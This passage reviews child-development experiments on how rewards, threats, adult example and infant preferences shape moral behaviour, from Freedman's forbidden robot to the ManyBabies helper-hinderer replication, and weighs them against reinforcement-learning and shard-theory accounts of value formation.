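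Jonathan Freedman measured behaviour instead of rankings in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He told boys not to play with a battery-powered robot, under a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, a different adult let them play with whatever was in the room. Most of the boys given the severe threat now played with the robot, but only about a third of those given the mild one did. In a comparison condition where the experimenter had stayed in the room the first time, the severity of the threat made little difference later. So the mild threat worked better only when the boys had resisted the robot while they could have got away with playing with it.

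The boys in the severe condition behaved as a rational learner would, since the man who had threatened them was gone. The restraint of most of the other boys is harder to explain, because the threat they received was milder and no longer applied either.

Mark Lepper found in 1973 that the effect of a mild threat could extend beyond children's opinion of a forbidden toy to their honesty. Three weeks after a forbidden-toy session, children who had resisted under a mild threat cheated less in an unrelated game, run by someone else, than children who had resisted under a severe one. A lower opinion of the toy cannot explain that difference. The mildly threatened children may have concluded that they were the kind of child who does as asked. BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, likewise interprets the toy rankings in terms of how children perceive their own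 behaviour.

More recent evidence casts doubt on dissonance theory itself. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led many laboratories in repeating a classic experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, the writers' attitudes shifted whether or not they had written freely, although the theory predicts a shift mainly in those who felt free to refuse. This result is a serious problem for Aronson and Carlsmith's explanation, but it is only indirect evidence about the toys because the replication did not involve four-year-olds or threats.

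### Rewards that backfire

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt pens. They promised one group a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon if they drew. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and a third got nothing. One to two weeks later the pens were back in the classroom, but no certificates were offered. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had got nothing and 18% for those who had got the surprise.

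Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, in which rewarding people for something they already like doing can make them like it less. Macmillan's *Social Influence* gives the usual explanation, that the children had come to see drawing as something one does to get a reward.

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello tested whether the same thing happens to kindness at an age when children have little experience of material rewards. An adult at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. When toddlers handed it back, some got a cube that made a jingling machine work, with the words "For this, you get a cube." Others got thanks and praise, and the rest got no response. After a child had helped five times, a second phase began in which the adult gave no cubes, thanks or praise. The experimenters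 put a musical toy in the opposite corner, so that a child had to stop playing to help.

Thirty-six children reached the second phase, 12 from each group. Children who had received no response helped in 89% of the trials, compared with 81% for praise and 53% for cubes. The difference between praise and no response was small enough to be due to chance, but the drop after cubes was not. Only two children stopped helping altogether, and both had received cubes.

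Because each group had only 12 children, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but other studies found similar effects. Richard Fabes and colleagues (1989) offered schoolchildren aged 6 to 12 a reward for helping with a task for children in hospital. The reward made them help less later, when they were free to choose, especially if their mothers favoured using rewards. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016), Julia Ulber, Katharina Hamann and Tomasello gave 96 three-year-olds a prize, praise or a neutral response for dividing things equally. Children who had received prizes were later less willing to give up some of their own share to make an unfair division equal.

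A replication in Colombia had a less clear outcome. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the toddler experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. Zapata counts this as agreement with the original, but most of the rewarded children in the original also kept helping, only less often. If every four-year-old helps with a task as easy as picking up a pen, an effect would be hard to detect. Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, found that incentives could reduce donations among adults, and Holzmeister and colleagues replicated the result in 2024.

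The largest summary of the older research is a 1999 meta-analysis by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan, who combined 128 experiments, most of them on puzzles, drawing and similar activities. They expressed each effect as

d = (average of the rewarded group − average of the unrewarded group) / standard deviation

The experiments measured how much people did an activity once they were free to choose. Rewards for taking part in the activity reduced this (d = −0.40), as did rewards for completing it (−0.36) and for doing it well (−0.28). Positive feedback increased it (+0.33). Tangible rewards tended to reduce it more in children than in college students, and praise tended to increase it less in children.

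Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger disputed how general the damage was. Their own meta-analyses found that rewards increase interest in dull tasks, and reduce interest in enjoyable ones mainly when people expect a tangible reward that has little to do with how well they do. The two camps disagreed bitterly over which studies to combine, but both found that a promised prize can reduce interest in something a child already enjoys, and neither found that praise usually does. The finding about dull tasks is important for moral education because many of the things parents want from children, such as owning up to a broken window, are not enjoyable to begin with.

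### Why the motive weakens

Simple reinforcement learning predicts the opposite of what the toddlers did. Suppose that helping feels worth 1 to a child and that a cube adds another 1. Set α at 0.2, as before, and leave out later rewards. A child who gets no cubes keeps an estimate of 1 for helping, while a child who gets five ends the first phase at 2 − 0.8⁵, or about 1.67. After nine more acts of help without a cube, her estimate is still about 1.09. It never falls below the other child's, so she should help at least as often as that child.

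The online textbook IntroPsych gives the behaviourist answer that a gold star is by definition a punisher if it makes a behaviour less frequent, whatever the teacher intended. Warneken and Tomasello's figures do not fit this well. Children who were earning cubes needed 6.2 trials on average to help five times, and children who got no response needed 6.1. A punisher should have slowed the children down while the adult was still handing it out, but their helping dropped only afterwards.

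The toddlers may have been disappointed. Leo Crespi showed in 1942 that rats used to a large amount of food run more slowly for a small amount than rats that have only ever had the small amount. A toddler who expects a cube and does not get one may be upset in the same way. Warneken and Tomasello give one average for all nine trials, so readers can't tell whether the children got over it. Disappointment explains the drawing study less well, because the children who got surprise certificates kept drawing after the certificates stopped. It could still be part of the explanation if a promise creates a stronger expectation than a surprise. Ulber and colleagues also ruled out the related possibility that children were retaliating against a partner who had stopped rewarding them.

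Another possibility is that children may infer from an offer of payment that a task is a chore, since adults do not usually pay them to do things they enjoy. Lepper and colleagues found support for something like this in 1982 without using a prize. They told preschoolers that they could do one enjoyable drawing activity only if they first did another, equally enjoyable one. The children later lost interest in whichever activity had come first. They had no prize to miss, so disappointment cannot be the reason. The result fits Warneken and Tomasello's suggestion that a reward turns something worth doing for itself into a means to something better.

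A child might also draw a conclusion about herself from praise. Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tested this in 1980 by varying only what an adult said after children gave some of the marbles they had won to poor children. The adult told some children that giving was a nice and helpful thing to do, and told others that they were nice and helpful people. Given new chances to help over the following weeks, eight-year-olds who had been called helpful people were more generous than those praised for the act. Among ten-year-olds, both kinds of praise worked about equally well, and among five-year-olds neither made much difference.

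Both groups of eight-year-olds got approval for the same act, so the amount of external reward cannot explain the difference between them. Seeing oneself as a helpful person can explain it, and would also explain why Lepper's children cheated less in a different game. But it is a poor explanation of the results with the cubes. If five-year-olds made little use of a remark about their character, 20-month-olds are unlikely to have reasoned about why they had picked up a pen. The overjustification effect may well have more than one cause. The offer of an exchange may be enough at 20 months, and children's ideas about themselves may contribute when they are older.

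### What this means for internal reward

These experiments are strong evidence against the view that children are kind only for what they get from others. Toddlers who received neither a cube nor thanks left a musical toy to help in about 90% of trials. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports that toddlers, unlike preschoolers and adults, help whether or not anyone is watching. External reward still matters to older children. Warneken and Tomasello, who call infants naturally altruistic in *The roots of human altruism* (2008), expect others' feedback to become more important as children grow up.

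An internal-reward theory can explain the unpaid helping, as long as helping feels good. The certificates also have a natural explanation in shard theory, in which a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it. A surprise certificate strengthens a child's interest in drawing if she was drawing for fun, whereas a promised one strengthens her interest in certificates because she was thinking about the certificate as she drew.

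Shard theory has more trouble explaining the effect of the cubes. By the same reasoning, the cubes should have given the toddlers a new interest in cubes without much changing their interest in helping, but they helped far less (53% against 89%). Shard theory needs an extra assumption, for instance that the adult's offer made the situation feel like a trade and so activated a different shard. That is plausible, but Pope and Turner's theory did not predict it. Giving toddlers the cubes as a surprise would test this assumption. If they went on helping as much as the children who got nothing, the drop would be due to the offer rather than the cube.

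Explaining the effects of Freedman's robot experiment and of Grusec and Redler's remarks requires a more elaborate reward function. A boy who leaves a robot alone weeks after a mild request may get some satisfaction from acting like a good boy, but only if his brain can produce reward from a thought about himself. Circuits that respond to sugar or smiles would not be enough without a lot of further learning, and nobody has worked out what that learning would be. Byrnes's proposal that people have an inborn drive to follow norms would explain the boy's behavior more easily, but it would require the genes to specify more.

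None of these studies could show where the toddlers' wish to help came from. Warneken and Tomasello needed children who already helped, so the 18 who did not reach five acts of help never entered the second phase. Five of those 18 moved freely around the room but never helped. Warneken and Tomasello allow that material rewards might do some good when a child has little inclination to help, and these are the children worried parents are most likely to reward. Even for children who did help, the reward treatment was only five cubes from a stranger, whereas a girl whose father thanks her for telling the truth may hear those thanks hundreds of times, from someone she loves, before she leaves home.

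## Experiments on copying what adults do and say

Psychologists use the word "modelling" when an adult influences a child by doing something in the child's view, rather than by telling the child to do it or rewarding the child for it. A father who thanks his daughter for telling the truth is rewarding her, but he also sets her an example, good or bad, whenever he speaks to someone in front of her. The best-known experiments on modelling concern aggression. Others tested whether children copy generosity, and whether an adult's example has more effect than an adult's advice.

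### The Bobo doll experiments

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) studied 72 children aged three to five at Stanford University's nursery school. A third of them sat making pictures while an adult in the opposite corner attacked a Bobo doll, a five-foot inflatable figure. The adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it on the head with a mallet, threw it in the air, kicked it about the room and shouted things like "Pow". Another third saw an adult quietly building with construction toys, and the rest saw no adult. The experimenter then annoyed every child by taking away some attractive toys, and led the child to another room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet and many other toys.

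Of the 24 children who had seen the adult attack the doll, 22 copied some of the adult's distinctive acts, while about 70% of the other children did none of them. About a third of the 24 also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, for example that the doll kept coming back for more. Nobody had rewarded the adult or the children, and the adult was no longer there.

Critics object that a Bobo doll is a toy made to be hit. Grant Noble reported in 1975 that one child arriving at such an experiment told her mother that this was the doll they had to hit. Guy Cumberbatch wrote in 1990 that children who had never played with a Bobo doll were five times as likely to copy the attack as those who had. The children may only have been learning from the adult how the toy worked, or what the experimenter wanted.

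Bandura and colleagues expected children to punch the doll without any demonstration, so they counted ordinary punches separately. The adult's example changed how the children attacked the doll but made no difference to the number of ordinary punches. The experiment is good evidence that children learn new acts by watching, but much weaker evidence that watching makes them more willing to hurt anyone. There was some sign of a wider effect. Girls who had watched the calm adult hit other objects with the mallet 0.5 times on average, compared with 13.1 times for girls who had seen no adult. But no one in the room could get hurt, so even this is only weak evidence of how the girls would treat another child.

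Several of the children disapproved when the attacker was a woman, and one remarked, "That's not the way for a lady to behave." They were judging the adult by ideas they already had about how men and women should behave.

In 1963 the same researchers compared the effects of live and filmed aggression. According to Psychology Wizard's study guide *BANDURA (1961, 1963a, 1965)*, 96 children saw an attack by a live adult, a filmed adult or a woman dressed as a cartoon cat, or saw no attack. The average number of aggressive acts was 83 after the live attack, 92 after the film, 99 after the cartoon and 54 without any model, according to the teaching site Themantic Education. The children copied the live adult more exactly, but Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that total aggression did not differ between the three kinds of model. Seeing aggression can apparently weaken a child's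 restraint even if the child does not copy it closely.

Neither experiment could show whether children who didn't copy an act had failed to learn it or had learned it but chosen not to perform it. Bandura separated these two possibilities in an experiment published in 1965.

1. Sixty-six nursery-school children watched a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll in unusual ways. They saw one of three endings.
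2. In one ending, a second adult praised the attacker as a champion and handed over sweets and soft drinks. In another, the second adult called the attacker a bully and delivered a spanking with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, the attack had no consequences. Psychology of Learning's *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence* describes these scenes.
3. Each child then played alone in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys, while observers counted how many of the filmed acts the child copied.
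4. Finally, the experimenter offered the child stickers and juice for every act the child could reproduce.

During free play, the children who had seen the attacker punished copied fewer acts than the others. Once they could earn stickers and juice, all three groups reproduced the acts equally well. The University of Texas at El Paso's page *Albert Bandura* concludes that the children who had seen the punishment had learned the acts but held back. The rewards could not have brought out acts they had never learned. The film's ending had influenced what the children chose to do, mainly among the girls. This is an effect of vicarious reinforcement, which means learning from seeing someone else rewarded or punished.

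For parents, the result means that a child who behaves well may still have learned how to behave badly. A copied act is also limited evidence of a child's values, because a girl who can repeat every blow may or may not want to do so.

Children can learn what an adult likes without coming to like it themselves. In *Effects of Vicarious Consequences on Children's Imitation*, Maeda and Kakazu (1985) had 72 Japanese children of about four and a half watch a woman point to her favourite picture on each of 12 slides. When asked afterwards which pictures she had liked, the children remembered about ten. When asked which ones they liked themselves, they matched her on an average of 5.11 slides when each slide showed two pictures and 2.39 when it showed four, fewer than the 6 and 3 expected from guessing.

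The experiment also qualifies Bandura's conclusion that consequences for the model have little effect on learning. When each slide showed four pictures, children who had heard the experimenter disapprove of the woman's choices remembered fewer of those choices than the other children did. Disapproval may lead a child to look elsewhere when the act is dull, whereas an attack on a clown holds a child's attention however it ends.

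### Whether copying depends on reward

Neal Miller and John Dollard argued in 1941 that children learn to imitate because they are rewarded for it. In their experiments, a child who followed a leader to one of two boxes found a reward there, and soon followed other leaders in other situations. Bandura replied that this explains how children learn to follow, but not how they learn an act they have never performed, since they must already have copied the act to be rewarded for copying it. In *Principles of Behavior Modification*, he points out that on this theory a mynah bird could learn the word "reinforcement" only by first uttering it by accident.

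In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) divides learning from a model into four parts. The child has to notice the act, remember it in images or words, be physically able to do it, and have a reason to do it. Reward matters most for the last part. It can also help with the first two, because a child who expects an act to be useful will watch more closely and go over it in her mind. But children who watched a film in a darkened room, with little else to look at, learned just as much whether or not they were promised a reward.

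Behaviourists had a stronger explanation for unrewarded copying than Miller and Dollard's theory. If adults have often rewarded a child for copying, resembling the adult may itself become rewarding, and the child will also copy acts that earn nothing. Donald Baer and colleagues tested this in 1967 with three children with severe intellectual disabilities who at first hardly imitated. After long training with food and praise, the children also copied some acts that never earned a reward, as long as these were mixed with acts that did. When the researchers gave food and praise at set times, whatever the children did, both kinds of copying declined. Both recovered when the rewards again depended on copying. Similarly, the thesis *Nonreinforced imitation in children* found that rewarding children for compliance made them copy more later, when copying earned them nothing.

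An earlier study of this kind, with a talking puppet, had less regular results. Bandura points out that a third of the children imitated the puppet just as much whatever the rewards, and about half of the others hardly copied the unrewarded act. So repeated external rewards can create a general habit of copying in children who lack one, but these experiments do not show that most children acquire the habit this way.

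Internal reward is harder to rule out. Bandura and colleagues suggested in 1961 that a watching child might silently rehearse the act and reward herself for it, but admitted that nobody had an adequate theory. Self-supervised learning explains more simply how the child learns the act, and shard theory can explain why she readily attacks the doll, since knocking it about is fun. Giving away winnings is a more demanding test, because the child has to give something up.

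### Generous deeds and generous words

James Bryan and Nancy Walbek published experiments in 1970 in which schoolchildren could give part of their winnings from a game to charity. The children first watched an adult who either gave or kept the winnings, and who either urged generosity, urged greed or said something neutral, so some children saw an adult urge generosity but keep the winnings. The children gave more if the adult had given, but what the adult said made no clear difference to how much they gave. They did speak more favourably of an adult who had urged generosity.

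In a 1975 experiment by Rushton, 140 children aged 7 to 11 won tokens and could donate some to a poor child. Children who had watched a generous adult gave 85% more than the norm, whether or not the adult had also preached generosity. When the adult gave generously but preached selfishness, the children still gave 49% more than the norm. Children who had watched a selfish adult gave less than the norm, even when the adult had told them to be generous.

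Eight weeks later, Rushton had the children play again. Those who had seen the adult give without preaching were now 31% more generous than those who had seen the adult give and also heard a sermon. Each combination of what the adult said and did included only about 20 children, too few to safely conclude that sermons do harm. More importantly, a single demonstration still influenced the children two months later, even though the adult had given them nothing for donating.

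An adult's example does not always make children more generous. In an experiment with 54 kindergarten children and 54 sixth-graders, neither an adult's words nor deeds significantly affected what the children gave. White (1967), in *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, found that watching an example was not enough by itself to make children more charitable in private when the stakes were reasonably high.

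Most of these experiments had children watch strangers, but Blake, Corbit and colleagues (2016), in *Give as I give*, asked parents to make either a generous or a stingy donation in front of their own children, aged three to eight. The children then donated in private. The study included 163 children in an American city and 154 in rural India. In both places, children gave less after seeing a parent be stingy. Only the Indian children gave more after seeing a parent be generous, and the parent's influence on them increased with the child's age.

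Because the researchers told the parents what to do, the children's genes or previous upbringing cannot explain these effects. A child who wants to keep her sweets but believes she should share them may take her mother's selfishness as a sign that sharing is optional. A generous example has to overcome the child's wish to keep the sweets. That would explain why children copied stinginess in both countries, but not why they copied generosity in only one.

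Ben-Ner, List and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Generosity*, tested nearly 150 children aged three to five and their parents. When parents and children chose separately, generous parents did not tend to have generous children. But when the researchers showed children what an adult had chosen, most of those who had not already divided things equally moved closer to the adult's choice. Children also influenced their parents, as parents of already generous children gave more when they knew the child would see their choice.

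### Talk and example at home

Taken alone, the laboratory studies suggest that parents should give to charity without talking about it. A First Look, a site for a communication textbook, calls exhortation one of the most used and least effective means of influence. However, a large American survey suggests that talking to children about giving does influence them.

*Raising Charitable Children* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used interviews with the same families in 2002–03 and 2007–08. Children reported whether they had given any of their own money to charity in the past year, even a few pennies. Their main carer, usually the mother, reported whether she ever talked to them about giving, and other interviews recorded whether the parents gave. About 71% of the children gave, 72% of the parents talked about giving and 68% of the parents gave.

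Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues compared 903 children with themselves five years earlier or later. Comparing different families would be misleading, because parents who talk about charity may differ from other parents in many ways. Children were about 13 percentage points more likely to give when a parent had started talking about giving, but no more likely when a parent had started giving. The parents' example seemed to have an effect only among girls who were not African American.

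Comparing a child with herself removes everything about her that stays the same, but not everything that changes. In a large sample, the estimate approaches

estimate = β + π₁ · σ²θ / [(π₁² + π₂²) · σ²θ + σ²u]

Here β is the true effect of talking. σ²θ measures how much children's generosity changes for other reasons, such as new friends, and σ²u measures how much parents' talking changes at random. π₁ is the change in how much a parent talks when this child becomes more generous for those other reasons, and π₂ is the change when a brother or sister does. The true effect is larger than 13 points if parents talk less to a child who has already become generous (negative π₁), and smaller if they talk more to a child who shows an interest (positive π₁).

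Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues think the first case is more likely, so they treat 13 points as a minimum. Ben-Ner's experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because the parents of generous children set a better example when the child could see it. A comparison of siblings interviewed at the same time found an effect of only 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance, but the comparison was imprecise because few parents had talked to one child and not the other.

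The laboratory and survey results may both be correct, because the studies measured different things. In the laboratory, a child sees an adult drop tokens into a box and gets the same choice a minute later. At home, a mother may give by cheque after her children are in bed, and the survey did not ask children whether they knew about their parents' gifts. The survey estimate also uses only changes in parents' giving, so a boy who has watched his father put money in the collection plate every Sunday since he was three adds nothing to it, however much he has learned from watching.

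Talk at home also differs from preaching in the laboratory, which consists of a few sentences from a stranger. A parent who talks about giving can explain what the money is for, answer questions and hand the child a coin for the collection. In Parke's experiments with forbidden toys, giving children a reason also worked when their fear of a buzzer was weak. However, talking about charity may simply help children remember their small donations when an interviewer asks. The survey is therefore a good reason not to dismiss talk, but it does not show that parents' example is useless.

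### Copying useless steps

Children sometimes copy more than they need to, which psychologists call over-imitation. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used it to fetch the reward through an opening at the front. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees and the children copied both steps. When it was transparent, they could see that the stick in the top hit a barrier. The chimpanzees then mostly left that step out, but the children still copied it.

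Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) tried to train preschoolers out of copying an adult's unnecessary actions. They praised the children for pointing out silly, unnecessary steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it. The children did this well, yet they still copied useless steps on new puzzle boxes, even after the experimenters told them to leave such steps out. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how an object works. In support of this, the children copied much less when the useless action was on a separate object that did not touch the box.

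Nicola McGuigan and colleagues found in 2011 that adults copied irrelevant steps more faithfully than young children did. This suggests that over-imitation is more than a mistake about causes, since people should grow out of such a mistake. Other experiments suggest that children copy in order to get on with people. Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter (2009) showed five-year-olds short films of moving shapes, and those who saw a group shut out one of the shapes later copied an adult more closely than those who did not. In an experiment by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank (2011), one adult included the useless steps and another left them out, and children tended to copy whichever adult was still in the room.

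Children may also think that the useless step is the proper way to do the task. Ben Kenward found in 2012 that most three- and five-year-olds objected when a puppet left the step out, even after it had reached the goal. A mistaken belief that the step is needed does not explain this well, because the puppet had already succeeded. A wish to please the adult does not fully explain why a child would care what a puppet does. These explanations can all be true at once, and any of them would give a child who is unsure why an adult tapped a box a reason to copy the tap.

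Over-imitation earns children no visible reward, but internal reward could still explain it. By the age of three, a child has copied adults thousands of times, often with a pleasant result, such as a lid coming off or her mother laughing. Shard theory could explain over-imitation as a habit formed by those results, which a few pointless taps on a box would do little to weaken. An inborn bias towards copying would lead to the same behaviour. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study children too young to have been rewarded much for copying.

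## Experiments on infants' helping and preferences

If babies favour kind strangers before anyone has had much chance to train them, training cannot be the whole reason people care about kindness. Experiments on infants therefore test for an inborn contribution more directly than experiments on schoolchildren can. The test is still imperfect, because most of the babies are at least five months old and have had plenty of time to learn that helpful people are good to have around. By six months, a baby has been fed more than a thousand times, usually by someone who came when it cried. Babies also cannot explain themselves, so researchers have to infer what they think from where they look and what they reach for.

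### The hill study

This line of research began with *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), in which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed a puppet show to babies of six and ten months. A red wooden disc with large plastic eyes, the Climber, went easily up a gentle slope and then tried twice to climb a steeper one, slipping back each time. The third attempt ended in one of two ways. In one, a second shape, the Helper, came from below and pushed the Climber to the top, where it bounced up and down as if pleased. In the other, the Hinderer came from above and pushed the Climber back, and it tumbled to the bottom. The two endings alternated until the baby's attention had dropped well below its starting level, which psychologists call habituation. An experimenter then held out the Helper and the Hinderer to see which one the baby would reach for.

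All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the Helper. If babies picked at random, all 12 six-month-olds would choose the Helper in about one of every 4,000 experiments. Other babies chose between a neutral character, which had neither helped nor hindered, and either the Helper or the Hinderer. They preferred the Helper to the neutral character, and the neutral character to the Hinderer.

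To test whether the babies just liked seeing things go up, the researchers replaced the Climber with a red disc that had no eyes and never moved by itself. This time, babies chose the shape that pushed the disc up the hill about as often as the one that pushed it down. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom suggested that the ability to judge people by how they treat others might be universal and unlearned.

Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The Climber bounced only after the Helper had pushed it up, and babies may enjoy watching it bounce. In their version of the show, ten-month-olds chose the Helper when the Climber bounced at the top and the Hinderer when it bounced at the bottom. When it bounced in both places, they had no preference.

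Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that Scarf's babies may not have understood what the Climber wanted. In the original show, the Climber's pupils were fixed pointing uphill, but in Scarf's they were loose, so it often seemed to be looking down. Hamlin showed babies aged 6 to 11 months films of the two versions, and made two new films that varied the eyes and the bouncing separately.

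| Film | Climber looks uphill | Climber bounces at the top | Babies who chose the Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original show | Yes | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf's show | No | Yes | 9 of 24 |
| New film without bouncing | Yes | No | 19 of 25 |
| New film with loose eyes | No | Yes | 12 of 25 |

The babies preferred the Helper only when the Climber looked towards the top, whether or not it bounced. This is a good answer to the objection about bouncing. However, Scarf's babies had favoured the Helper when the Climber bounced at the top, and Hamlin's babies, watching a film of that show, did not. The two laboratories got different results from nearly the same material, so something other than the eyes or the bouncing may also affect what babies choose.

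### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2018, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. Across the different shows, 68% of infants chose the character who had behaved well. The estimate fell to 64% after they corrected for the fact that studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

While 64% is still a majority, it is far below the 26 out of 28 found in 2007. If 64% were the true figure, an experiment with 28 babies would give a result that lopsided only about once in 2,000 attempts. Either the original show was unusually good at bringing out the preference, or the first result was partly luck or had an unidentified flaw.

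Several laboratories had failed to find the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat a live show in which one puppet helps another open a box and a third slams it shut. In the original study, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the Helper, but neither attempt found a reliable preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the Helper. If 64% of all infants would choose the Helper, a sample of 32 would still show 16 or fewer doing so about 7% of the time, so this failure alone was not decisive.

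Hamlin helped to lead a much larger study by ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports the results. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used a standard film of the hill. They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. Among infants who saw the Climber helped and hindered, 49.34% chose the Helper. Among those who saw the characters push a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

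If about half of the 567 babies saw the version with the Climber, the margin of error on the first figure is roughly six percentage points, so the true figure for this film is very unlikely to be near 64%, let alone 93%. The study excluded 44% of the babies tested, which is a large share, but excluding many babies is normal in this kind of research. Hamlin's experiments on bouncing excluded 53 of 151.

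The published paper contained one result that might have encouraged defenders of the original finding. Infants who had habituated seemed more likely to choose the Helper, or the character that pushed upwards, than infants who had not (53.29% against 49.21%). One could have argued that babies who took in the show did prefer the Helper. In a *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025), Kelsey Lucca and colleagues withdrew this result. Their model had the form

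log-odds of choosing the Helper or upward pusher = b₀ + b₁ · H + b₂ · C + b₃ · H · C

where H records whether the infant habituated and C which version it saw. They had coded C as 1 for the version with the Climber and 0 for the lifeless object. With C at 0 the last two terms vanish, so b₁ described only the infants who had watched the lifeless object. When they recoded C as 0.5 and −0.5, b₁ became an average over both versions and fell from 0.70 to 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.63. The main figures and the conclusions stayed the same.

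Some researchers attribute the failure to replicate to the film. Babies may follow live puppets better than a recording, and some have suggested that this recording was too fast. Michael Frank, a psychologist who took part in the project, takes the possibility seriously in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). He points out that the study tested many babies but used only one set of stimuli, and that other large collaborations have found that results vary more with the procedure than with the population. Frank thinks the original finding may have been a false positive, or the preference may be real but psychologists do not know how to bring it out reliably.

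The switch from puppets to video cannot fully explain the failures to find a preference for the Helper. The babies in Hamlin's 2015 experiments also watched videos, and 20 of 24 chose the Helper in the original show. Salvadori and colleagues used live puppets and still did not find the preference.

In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested babies at home over Zoom. The babies watched a recorded show in which a puppet drops a ball and another puppet either gives it back or takes it away. The 11-month-olds looked longer at the puppet that had given it back. According to the notes to *Episode 32* of It's Innate, a podcast about child development, Hamlin has also had trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory but not online. If video were causing such failures, one would expect more trouble online than in the laboratory.

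Woo and colleagues also found that the preference was easily disrupted. When a puppet behaved out of character in one of five scenes, the results were mixed if that scene came last, and the preference disappeared if it came first. This seriously limits how far the finding applies outside the laboratory, where a father may hand his daughter a ball in the morning and take scissors away from her in the afternoon.

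Woo and colleagues consider the general preference for helpful characters robust because infants have shown it in many different scenes and the meta-analytic average still supports it despite failed replications. But that average, from Margoni and Surian, came years before the largest failed replication, and corrections for publication bias rely on guesses about unpublished studies. The evidence is now too uneven to support a strong claim about what babies are born with. Even if infants showed the preference again with a slower film, an ability that depends so much on the pace of a puppet show would be unlikely to guide them in everyday situations, which are more confusing.

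### Newborns

The youngest babies in these experiments already had months of experience. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, mostly avoided this problem by testing babies about five days old in a hospital in Catania, Italy. Each baby sat on a parent's lap in front of two short films that played side by side in a loop, while a camera recorded where the baby looked. The characters were plain grey balls without faces.

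One experiment showed newborns a ball moving up to another ball on one side of the screen and backing away from it on the other. Another used a simplified hill, with one ball pushing a struggling ball to the top on one side and to the bottom on the other. The newborns looked at the helping scene for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering scene for 30.1 seconds, and 14 of 18 looked longer at helping. In a comparison group, the ball on the hill was lifeless and did not try to climb. Those newborns showed no reliable preference (31.6 seconds for the upward push and 37.5 for the downward one). When the researchers repeated the main condition with 18 new babies, the averages were 45.2 and 28.2 seconds, and again 14 looked longer at helping.

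Babies could not have learned about scenes like these in the womb, and at five days old they have had little chance to learn about them since. If the result holds up, their interest in them is probably unlearned. However, each group had only 18 babies, all from one hospital. The repeat did not include the lifeless ball, because Geraci was changing universities and lost access to newborns. In the first version of the hill experiment, the whole difference came from the first of two one-minute showings. During that minute, the babies who saw the lifeless ball looked longer at the downward push, which the researchers had not expected. With so few babies, patterns like these may be due to chance.

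It is also unclear what longer looking means, since people can look at something, such as a car crash, without approving of it. In the helping film, the climbing ball's efforts and the push it receives go in the same direction, while in the hindering film they go in opposite directions. The comparison film removes the ball's efforts and therefore this difference. A newborn who simply likes to see movements that agree would produce the same results. Geraci and colleagues accept that the babies may have responded to this social alignment rather than to anything moral, and suggest that the visual system itself may pick out some types of interaction.

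Experiments on chicks can exclude experience more completely, because researchers can hatch and keep them in the dark. Geraci and colleagues cite evidence that female chicks with no visual experience may avoid an aggressor more than its victim. Animals can apparently inherit some sensitivity to how others behave, though the chicks may only be protecting themselves.

If five-day-old babies really cared about helpful strangers, that would be hard to reconcile with shard theory, but a tendency to look at certain patterns of movement would not be. Pope and Turner think simple inborn circuits can produce tendencies of this sort, such as looking at large eyes. This one could direct babies' attention to the scenes from which they later learn to care about people.

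### Helping with and without encouragement

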